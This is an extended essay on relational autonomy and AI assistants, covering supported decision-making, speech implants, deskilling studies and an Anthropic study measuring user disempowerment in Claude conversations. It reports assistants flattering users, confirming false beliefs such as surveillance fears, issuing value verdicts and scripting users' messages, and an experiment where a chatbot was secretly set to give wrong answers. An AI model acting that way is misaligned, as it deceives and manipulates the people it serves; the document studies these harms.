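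Oshana, a defender, replies that bad conditions diminish people's autonomy and that describing this in a theory does them no harm. Khader answers that philosophers can choose between reasonable definitions and should consider how others will use them. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to preserve autonomy. Natalie Stoljar, another defender, replies that people need the freedom to act against oppressive norms, but nobody has to force them to use it. Khader objects that this doesn't explain why having an opportunity should matter more than taking it, and that some opportunities, like the chance to live free of rubella, are best secured by compulsion.

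Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three parts: self-determination, which includes having real opportunities; self-governance, the skills for making and carrying out decisions; and self-authorization, regarding oneself as entitled to decide. Khader grants that, on this view, a person could lack opportunities and still be fully competent to choose. But she argues that unless self-governance takes priority, someone could still claim to have increased a woman's autonomy by imposing options on her that she doesn't want. If self-governance does take priority, it looks like the true core of autonomy.

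Khader seems right that a lack of options should never be a reason to overrule someone, though it can be grounds for complaint against whoever controls the options. This matters for AI because some of the heaviest users may have few people to turn to. A rule that kept lonely people away from chatbots to protect their autonomy would treat them much as a rule against hair straightening would treat Lydia. Rules about what a company may do with their reliance would not overrule them in this way.

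### Whether a machine can be one of the relations that matter

In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) argue that machines can belong to the network of relations that supports a person's autonomy. They begin with decision theory, using the example of a woman choosing health insurance for the next ten years. She thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems, and she scores each outcome by how much she would like it.

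| Option | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

The expected value weights each score by its probability, so premium insurance gets 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Going without insurance has the highest expected value. But people often misjudge risks and undervalue distant benefits. If a chatbot showed her that her risk was actually 60%, premium insurance would get 4.8, basic 4.4 and no insurance 4. She would change her decision without changing what she wants. Kempt and colleagues say this kind of help supports autonomy, and they contrast it with removing options or changing the scores through rewards and penalties.

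Other influences are harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot made her feel so irresponsible about being uninsured that the 10 fell to 4. Going without would then come to only 3.2, and she would buy basic insurance. Friends and relatives often change what people want in this way, and on a relational account such influence is partly how people come to have values. So the table alone can't separate support from undue influence. Kempt and colleagues acknowledge that automation could make the two harder to tell apart.

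They also imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion. She can't discuss it with her family or most of her friends because she fears their disdain. A chatbot lets her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find information about clinics. A real chatbot might steer her decision or keep a record that somebody else could read. Still, the example is a good counterexample to the assumption that human relationships always support autonomy better than machines do.

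Kempt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people should not automate their relationships, even though machines can help them keep and widen the ones they have. Their reasons are that a chatbot tailors its replies by matching a user to patterns in data without judging her character, that it has no interests of its own, and that nobody can sensibly blame it for a mistake.

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, are more pessimistic. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without observing themselves. Zhang and Varshney argue that this knowledge depends on other people who can ask "Why?" and challenge the answer. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan but can defer to the captain, who knows it and shares the aim of reaching harbour. An artist whose AI tool shaded part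 of a drawing may be able to explain the shading only by saying that the AI did it that way. They argue that the artist can't defer to the tool in the same way, because it isn't conscious and can't share an aim or recognise anyone as acting for reasons.

If recognition has to come from a conscious being, and AI systems are not conscious, then an AI can't replace all of a person's human relationships. This doesn't mean people lose agency whenever they work with one. A friend can still ask the artist why the shading stayed in, and the artist can reply that it makes the robot look friendly. Nadia has a partner, a friend and colleagues who can question her in the same way. She would lose recognition only if the assistant displaced those relationships.

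Another reason to keep those people around is that someone who talks mainly to an assistant that takes orders gets little practice at being contradicted. Zhang and Varshney cite research by Tschopp and colleagues suggesting that people often relate to conversational AI through a hierarchy of command and obedience. In that hierarchy, the assistant's role is closer to the Deferential Wife's than to her husband's.

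Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, agree that respect from others is part of autonomy and that machines can't give it. But they say a clock ought to show the right time, though it has no duty to. In the same sense, an AI system ought not to manipulate people, decide for them what is best or encourage them to defer when they could form their own judgment. The corresponding duties fall on the people who design, sell, use and regulate it.

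### The company behind the assistant

Unlike the Deferential Wife, who knows whose wishes she is following, Nadia may believe she is following only her own, while a company decides what her assistant remembers and how heavily it weighs pay. Schiller and colleagues consider the reply that human personal assistants have always acted on their employers' behalf. They add that the models behind AI assistants can analyse people's preferences and might tamper with those preferences to reach an objective. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which is about AI companions, warns that systems may exploit users' reliance to keep them engaged. It also cites research on people who withdrew from human relationships as they became more involved with a companion.

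If Oshana is right, a company's power over its users matters for their autonomy even if the company never abuses it, just as the serf lacks autonomy under a kind lord. The comparison is too strong for most users, who, like Nadia, can close their accounts, while the serf could not simply leave the manor. But leaving gets harder for Nadia with every note she dictates, especially if she can't take the notes with her.

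The company is also harder to question than the husband, whose wife could ask him why he wants to move. If Nadia asks the assistant why it now gives more weight to pay, it may produce a plausible explanation, but that is not the company's own account of the change. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, draw on Iris Marion Young's view that injustice consists mainly of domination and oppression, and argue that AI needs democratic control and fair procedures. A fair procedure would tell Nadia about such a change, give her the company's reasons, and provide a way to object.

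### Support in making decisions

Some people can govern their lives only if someone helps them think or communicate. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Legal capacity includes the power to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. A guardian exercises that power for the person, usually in what the guardian takes to be the person's best interests, whereas in supported decision-making the person keeps it. A supporter might explain a lease in simpler words, talk through what living alone would be like or interpret the gestures of someone who doesn't speak.

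In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to replace guardianship with support. If nobody can establish what a person wants despite real efforts, the committee asks for the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than a judgment about their best interests. Australia and Canada had already declared, when they ratified the convention, that they understood it to allow others to make decisions for a person in some circumstances. The two countries' position is easiest to defend for people who give almost no sign of what they want, because a supporter's interpretation of their will may be little more than the supporter's own opinion.

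The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that a person can share even the work of forming an idea of a good life. As Cash argued about responsibility, people don't have to be the sole source of their own thoughts. Silvers and Francis compare a trustee who helps someone with a cognitive disability to a prosthesis. An artificial leg does some of the work of a missing one, but the wearer still decides where to walk. Similarly, a trustee can do part of a person's thinking without replacing that person's ideas with the trustee's own. Suppose a trustee notices that a man is calm in gardens and distressed in crowded rooms, finds him a quiet home with a garden, and watches how he responds. The man could not have stated this preference, but the trustee inferred it from his reactions and will revise that conclusion if he is unhappy there.

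One weakness of the comparison is that a trustee may have preferences of their own, such as a liking for gardens, while an artificial leg has none about where to walk. The comparison therefore describes what a good trustee achieves, but not how anyone can tell whether a particular trustee has achieved it.

The prosthesis does fit the UN committee's view that independence is more than doing things by oneself. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), which deals with assistive technology, defines dependence as lacking the power to achieve one's own aims. A woman whose assistant dresses her at the time she chooses is less dependent in this sense than one who dresses herself on an institution's schedule. Designers should therefore help people set the terms of their assistance, whether or not they end up doing more by themselves.

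### Speaking through an implant

ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, can leave people unable to speak. They may be ready to answer for their choices but have no practical way to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that an implant that decodes attempted speech served one patient, Casey Harrell, through two years of independent daily use, and that he was able to work full time. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes newer work that turns brain signals directly into sound with a delay of 10 milliseconds. In a reanalysis, 94% of words were intelligible, though experts say the system still needs real-time tests. A 58-year-old trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS used an implant to sing a scale.

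Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He types with the implant and also has Grok, Musk's chatbot, draft replies for him on social media. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* repeats a concern from MIT Technology Review that this makes it harder to distinguish what Smith means to say from what Grok suggests.

A figure like 99% makes sense for Harrell because researchers can compare what the device produced with the particular words he was trying to say. Grok's drafts can't be checked this way, because Smith may not have chosen any words before he sees them. He might approve a sentence that is only roughly what he thinks because a better one would take him much longer. Using drafts can still be reasonable, since slow replies can shut a person out of a conversation, and Smith should decide how much precision to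 give up for speed. Nadia makes the same trade-off when she sends a draft unchanged, but she has less excuse because she can type.

Even decoding involves some guesswork. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) explains that speech implants combine brain signals with a language model's predictions of likely words, so fluent output may be partly inferred. Suppose a man tries to say that he is not ready to move into a care home, and the device says that he is now ready. His family would hear a natural sentence and have no reason to doubt it.

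### Safeguards for dependence that supports agency

Article 12 requires support to respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, suit the person's circumstances, last no longer than necessary and undergo regular independent review. *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends that implants display a confidence level for their output, let users undo output quickly and let them limit how much the language model completes. It proposes describing systems that paraphrase or predict as "co-expression", clearly labelling the source of each part of the output and letting users opt out. The table pairs these measures with equivalents for Nadia.

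| Danger | Supporter or trustee | Speech implant | Nadia's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper's ideas replace the person's | Checks each interpretation against how the person responds | Marks inferred words and lets the user limit completion | Asks for her view first and marks which words are hers |
| A mistake takes effect before the person can correct it | Waits for agreement where possible | Offers confirmation, veto and quick undo | Shows her important messages before sending them |
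| The helper serves someone else | Has no stake in the decision | Never inserts promotional text | Takes no payment for ranking a job higher |
| Nobody notices a problem | Answers to an independent reviewer | Undergoes tests of whether the model hides errors | Undergoes outside audits of its advice |

Requiring users' approval protects them only weakly if refusing is difficult. *When History Overrides Intent* therefore examines both whether users can revise an earlier direction and whether they keep authority over the final step. Someone who told a supporter last year that they wanted to live near their sister must be able to change their mind without proving the old preference was a mistake.

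Support also has to continue. If a supporter dies, the person needs a new one who can learn what the old one knew, and Harrell would lose his means of answering people if nobody maintained his implant. Article 12 requires that support last only as long as necessary, which guards against control that outlives its purpose but does not justify taking a means of communication away from someone who still needs it.

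### Whether Nadia can answer for her choice

Suppose Nadia's friend asks her in person why she wants to give up patients. If Nadia says that the management job ranked first, she has reported a result without giving a reason for it. When the friend asks why regular hours should count for so much, Nadia repeats the assistant's explanation. Walsh argues that someone whose justifications always rely on another's conclusions doesn't show a capacity for self-management. She quotes the philosopher Garnett, who describes the lives of deferential wives as "not so much self-authored as ghost-written".

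Nadia's reasons don't have to come from her originally, though. Suppose she says that she saw how badly the rota treated the junior nurses when she ran the ward for a week, and that she thinks she could fix it. The assistant may have helped her put this into words. Her friend objects that managers spend most of their time on budgets. If Nadia admits that she dislikes budgets and explains why she would put up with them, or finds out how much time they take, she is answering for her choice as Westlund requires, even if she doesn't win the argument.

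Nadia doesn't have to put her phone away either. Such a rule would exclude Harrell, who needs a device to say anything, and Otto, who needs his notebook to remember what he has decided. She may look up what she wrote that week. But if she reads out the assistant's reply to each objection, her friend is again arguing with the assistant. Her friend could check for this by asking what would make her turn the job down. An assistant can suggest an answer to that too, but Nadia has to be able to say whether it is true.

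Nadia's fluent answers are less reassuring if she has rehearsed them with the assistant for two months. Walsh would also ask whether she could take the specialist clinical job seriously when her wish first formed. If the assistant's searches had made that job seem unavailable, her choice had a poor start, and she can improve on it by considering the job properly now.

Suppose Nadia does all this and still applies for the management post. The company could still delete her notes tomorrow or change the weights again without telling her, so on Oshana's account she may have less power over this part of her life than she should. That is a reason to make demands of the company, but not to overrule Nadia, who has explained what she wants and why.

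## What reliance does to skill and the ability to catch errors

Nadia could defend her choice to her friend because eleven years on a surgical ward had taught her what a bad rota does to junior nurses. A nurse who had relied on AI since her first shift might want the same job but know much less about what it involves. Self-government requires competence as well as one's own values, and people keep most skills only by using them.

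*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines this loss one domain at a time. It defines domain-specific autonomy as the capacity to govern one's actions in a particular area of skill, such as diagnosing patients or auditing accounts. This autonomy requires skilled competence, meaning the ability to make informed judgments in that area, and authentic value-formation, which unnoticed shifts in opinion can damage. A person can lose autonomy in one area and keep it in others.

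### How competence declines

People get worse at what they stop practising, as many did at mental arithmetic once they had calculators. As an example of what they call cognitive deskilling, Buijsman and colleagues cite finance professionals who said that the more they relied on decision-support systems, the less they knew about their customers and the less they could do unaided. In metacognitive deskilling, people lose confidence in their unaided judgment. A doctor might still diagnose well alone but no longer trust the diagnosis enough to contradict a computer.

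Monitoring weakens for a different reason. AI systems rarely give signs that they are failing, whereas a broken shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing is about to spoil a scan. A wrong answer from an AI system usually looks just like a right one, and the system may give it a high confidence rating. Users therefore have few cues for when to stop relying on the system and start examining it, so some accept wrong answers and others reject right ones.

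People may also notice an error and go along with it. The NarxCare system predicts whether a patient who asks for opioid painkillers might be addicted. It uses the patient's whole history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows that the pet's painkillers triggered a warning has a good reason to ignore it. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises can get a reputation as overprescribers and risk losing their licence or being prosecuted.

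Buijsman and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as a harm. If a coder gets worse at writing code alone, but writes better code with an AI than they ever did without one, the loss may not be a problem. People often give up autonomy in one task to gain more in pursuing larger goals. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about losing control over decisions and values. Their claim about the coder depends on whether the coder does better with the AI, which experiments can test.

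### Learning with an assistant

*Tool and Trainer* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people do while using AI from their unaided performance, meaning how well they do alone after having had access to it. Only unaided performance shows whether they have learned anything.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes, a second had a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that gave hints without giving away the answer.

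KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse when later tested without it. The hint-giving version prevented this harm. Pupils who used it solved 127% more practice problems but scored about the same on the test as those who had practised alone. The experiment covered one school and one subject over a few sessions, so it can't show what years of such practice would do.

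Working programmers had a similar problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding the library's concepts, reading code, and finding and diagnosing errors. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

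The gap was widest on debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by having to fix those errors. They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
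|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

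The two people with the highest average quiz score let the AI write their code, like the four fastest, but then questioned it until they understood the result. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have chosen better approaches. The experiment took about an hour, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which need even less human participation, to reduce learning further.

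In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help to influence how much of it people used. In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with help available only in the middle one. One group could buy hints cheaply, another had to pay more, and a third got none. Between the first and last phases, people without hints sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. The evidence that these gains differed is weak by the usual statistical standard, and all three groups ended up equally accurate.

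People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for a hint gained more skill. The number of hints made no difference once Wu and colleagues had accounted for that effort and for people's initial ability. This is a correlation, but it fits the pattern among the programmers. It also suggests why surveys disagree about AI and thinking. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, found that Chinese undergraduates who made more use of AI rated their own critical thinking higher, mainly if they were good at judging and using its feedback. These self-ratings may be wrong.

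AI can also leave people better at their work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant were faster than before they had it, even during outages. They may have learned good answers by seeing them repeatedly. Nobody knows how common either outcome is across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments measure learning in small groups, while companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned.

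### Doctors who already had the skill

The pupils and programmers failed to gain a skill. Deskilling, strictly speaking, means losing a skill one already has, and the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

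The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, by doctors who had each done more than 2,000. In the three months before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so its size is uncertain.

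Its cause is uncertain too. The centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose an ability. They may have kept it but paid less attention on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse.

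With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved by themselves before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. So these doctors don't fit the coder's case, in which the person and the AI together do better, making up for the lost skill.

Other evidence is more reassuring, at least for beginners. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* describes a trial in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after losing it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and procedures, the last figure was no different from the first, so these doctors had neither learned from the AI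 nor become worse. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study compared only six people.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who puts less effort into scanning for growths can put more into exposing every part of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Nobody has shown that the Polish doctors redirected their effort this way. Budzyń and his co-authors replied in the same exchange of letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials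 to find out whether the effect is real.

### Following a wrong answer

People can fail to catch an AI's errors without having lost any skill. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, instead of working one out, "cognitive surrender." In the paper's first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

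People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They used it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they received. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

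The figure of 79.8% partly reflects the choice of puzzles. People working alone got more than half of them wrong, so many would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done on each puzzle did not eliminate this harm. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes.

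Vigilance may also fade over a working day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of the first three patients on their daily schedule and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, they found them in about 40% of patients throughout the day. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts and lost the benefit of the AI by the fourth patient, while keeping their own skill.

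### A model of joint accuracy

Checking matters more in some settings than in others, and a simple model shows why. Suppose an AI answers correctly with probability p and a person reviews every answer. The person wrongly overrules a share o of the correct answers and corrects a share d of the wrong ones. The probability that the final answer is right is then

p(1 − o) + (1 − p)d.

Joint accuracy is the share of answers that the AI gets right and the person leaves alone, plus the share that the AI gets wrong and the person corrects. If an AI is right 95% of the time, and a careful reviewer overrules 2% of its correct answers and fixes 60% of its errors, joint accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 96.1%. With a passive reviewer who never overrules a correct answer and fixes only 10% of the errors, it is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5%. The passive reviewer catches a sixth as many errors, but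 joint accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points lower.

The AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. The careful reviewer misses 20 of them and adds 19 by overruling correct answers, for a total of 39. The passive reviewer misses 45 and adds none. A manager who saw only the totals would need roughly 17,500 decisions from each reviewer to detect the difference reliably. Planting a couple of dozen known errors among the AI's answers would show much sooner that the careful reviewer catches more of them.

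The difference becomes obvious when the AI's accuracy drops, perhaps because the cases are unlike those it was trained on. In the table, each reviewer's habits stay the same and only the AI's accuracy changes.

| AI accuracy | With the careful reviewer | With the passive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 97.6% | 99.1% |

At 99%, the passive reviewer does better, because the careful one overrules more correct answers than the AI's total number of wrong ones. In general, a reviewer improves on the AI alone only if (1 − p)d is greater than p × o. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones, a ratio of less than three. If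 they reviewed a 95% accurate AI at those rates, at best 89.1% of the final answers would be correct. They might behave differently with an AI that was usually right.

So a coder who stops checking a very accurate AI may produce better programs, as Buijsman and colleagues suggest. But the model weights all errors equally, even though a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look. It also treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, but as an AI improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers get less practice at spotting them.

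For this reason, Buijsman and colleagues would rather give people work of their own than have them correct an AI's work. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI each examined the scans independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists did, with much less work. The radiologist also kept reading scans as before, so the skill stayed in use. Where people do have to review an AI's work, warnings about unusual cases can help them decide when to look harder, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off. They also recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately.

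### Which lost skills matter to self-government

On the extended view, a coder's knowledge of a library may have moved into an AI system, much as the museum's address moved into Otto's notebook. The competence that counts is then that of the coder and the AI together. Many programmers seem to accept this exchange. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported reading documentation less often when they used AI. The researchers conclude that engineers are learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, and are instead getting better at designing software and directing AI agents.

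But some part of the coupled system has to notice when it goes wrong. Otto can't check the address from memory, but he would realise something was wrong if he found no museum there. A coder who can't debug may learn of a fault only when customers complain. The skills most important to keep are therefore the ones that the rest of the system lacks. If a second program caught the errors reliably, the coder could give up debugging too, but would still need to know what the software was for and whether it served that purpose. Supporters of embedded cognition would say that the coder has lost a skill and now relies on an external aid, but they could give the same advice about which skills to keep.

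Relational accounts of autonomy also include skills that matter even when the output is excellent. If a colleague asks why a program deletes old records, a coder who understands the choice can defend it or admit a mistake, while one who doesn't can only report that the AI wrote it that way. Self-trust is also at risk. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, most participants said they learned less deeply with AI, and one sometimes felt that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". That doubt may be accurate. If it is, reassurance would not help, but practice might.

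Losing a skill can make a company's power over its users harder to escape, though it doesn't always disempower people. A programmer who can no longer work without a particular product has to accept its price and its updates, which on Oshana's account is a loss of autonomy even if the product is good. By contrast, the doctor who gives in to NarxCare still has the skill to see that the prediction is wrong but can't safely act on that judgment. This doctor needs a rule that protects reasonable disagreement, because more training wouldn't solve the problem.

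Nadia could forget how to write an application letter and still run her own life. It would be worse if she could no longer tell that a summary of her notes was wrong, or if she stopped asking herself what she wanted before she asked the assistant. Her nursing could suffer in the same way if she works in a hospital that uses AI to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If she looked for the signs only when an alert appeared, she would miss patients whom the system missed and gradually lose the ability to judge whether an alert made sense. If she assesses patients herself before she looks at the screen, she keeps practising that judgment and finds out how often she and the system disagree.

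## How lost autonomy is measured in conversations with assistants

A hospital can test whether a nurse still recognises sepsis without the alerts, but it has no comparable test for whether her values are still her own. Some researchers have looked for evidence in what people write to AI assistants. The first large study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, used AI models to rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

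### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above wildlife. Or, even if they know the facts and what they care about, it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

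The definition concerns how people see, judge and act within their circumstances, so even a prisoner can count as empowered. Oshana would object that prisoners lack power over their lives however clearly they think. The definition also leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which humanity as a whole loses influence as AI replaces people in the economy and culture. Lost skills count only if people need them to see accurately or to judge and act on their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device doesn't count.

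The definition resembles Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts in emphasizing authentic values, but neither of their tests requires true beliefs. People can be wrong about a lot and still run their own lives. There is still good reason to include beliefs, because someone may end a relationship they value if an assistant wrongly convinces them that their partner is spying on them. Reflecting on their values would not reveal the mistake.

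### Potential and actual disempowerment

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the power of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health. That power creates a potential for harm even when the doctor uses it well. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened.

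| What goes wrong | Sign of potential | Sign of actual disempowerment | Conversations with the actual sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a false belief or fails to correct it | The user states or acts on a false belief that the AI created or strengthened | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user adopts a value from the AI and later disowns it | None detected |
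| Actions | The user leaves value-laden decisions or messages to the AI | The user acts on the AI's guidance and regrets it | 0.018% |

The signs for values and actions resemble Christman's test, since regretting or disowning something is a way of feeling alienated from it. But they detect this feeling only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. They miss someone who takes on an assistant's values and is content with them, as well as someone who regrets a message a month later and tells a friend. Finding no actual distortion of values is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred.

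Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. Authority projection means treating the assistant as a superior, for example by calling it "Master". Attachment means bonding with it as a friend or romantic partner. Reliance and dependency means needing it to get through the day, and vulnerability covers crises, isolation and similar distress. None of these is itself disempowerment, but conversations that rated higher on them generally had more disempowerment potential and more signs of actual harm. Of the study's measures, these factors come closest to a relational account of autonomy, but they mostly concern the user's relationship with the AI and capture other relationships only when the user mentions them.

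### How Claude rated the conversations

First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors, and wrote summaries of what happened. Finally, software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

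Under the instructions for Opus, a student who hands in an AI-written essay shows no potential for action distortion in a science class but mild potential in an ethics class, because the topic involves values. An assistant that recommends a job because the user said they value stability is applying the user's own value, but one that recommends it because it pays more is making a value judgment for the user, unless the user has said that pay comes first.

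Nadia's assistant crossed that line when the silent update gave pay more weight. But Opus could detect this only if the conversation included what she had said about pay. It would more easily detect that she asked whether to apply, what to write and how to follow up. Those requests almost exactly match the instructions' example of moderate potential, though Nadia might have thought hard about each answer.

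To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could distort their count. Opus rated 0.076% of all conversations, about 1,140, as having severe potential for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of those cases would be false alarms. A check of 50 conversations can't rule this out. In a separate test, the first filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. The comparisons between topics are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

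Claude was also judging conversations with Claude. If its training left it unable to detect some kinds of flattery, it could both flatter users and fail to detect that flattery when judging. Sharma and colleagues published their judging instructions, so other researchers can use them with a different company's model or to judge a different assistant.

### Where the potential was highest

Severe potential to distort beliefs was more common than severe potential to distort value judgments or actions, though each of the latter two appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Severe vulnerability was more common still, at about one conversation in 300.

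Moderate or severe potential for some kind of lost autonomy varied widely by topic. It appeared in roughly 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health or society, but in under 1% of those on software. Because software made up about 40% of all conversations, an overall average is a poor guide to the rate among people who use an assistant mainly for personal advice.

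Assistants distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing. For example, a user suspected that relatives or the government were watching them, the assistant emphatically confirmed it, and the user built a larger theory on that confirmation. Users seeking value judgments typically asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and assistants gave them a verdict. Some assistants also scripted users' actions, writing romantic messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

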